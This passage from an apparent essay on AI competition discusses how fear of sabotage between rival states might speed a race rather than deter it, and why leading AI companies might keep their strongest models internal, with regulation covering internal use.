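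Hendrycks and colleagues' argument requires only that governments fear sabotage enough to hold back, but that fear could instead make them hurry, or spread their computers around and hide their progress. Chip controls may add to the danger, because a country with few advanced data centres has less to lose if its rival retaliates against them, and more reason to expect that it cannot catch up by competing. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superhuman AI, so talk of a permanent victory could help to start a race.

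### Keeping the best models in-house

A leader can also deny rivals its best models by not releasing them. Leading companies already have stronger models than the ones they sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that METR's data on public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included.

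Selling access to a model pays for the next one and attracts researchers. But competitors can use the model in their own research and train their models on its answers, and serving customers takes chips that the company's own researchers could use. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. If chips are scarce, that is roughly the revenue the company gives up for each researcher. As models do more of the research, using them internally becomes worth more, and selling access helps competitors more.

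Competition discourages companies from withholding their best models. In September, when Google's and OpenAI's best models had the same score, either company would have lost customers to the other by withholding its model, without slowing its rival down. But a company far ahead could sell a model slightly better than its rivals' best, keep most of its customers and use a much stronger model for research. Investors would have little reason to object, because the company's revenue would hardly change.

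Rules can push companies the same way. If testing and reporting requirements applied only to released models, the easiest way to avoid them would be to keep a model internal. The law that Amodei proposes would also cover internal use, which would remove that incentive. Without such coverage, governments that judge rivals by their public models could underestimate a leader that was withholding its best ones. Rivals that suspected a leader of withholding models might also overestimate its lead, and have no way to check before deciding whether to sabotage it.
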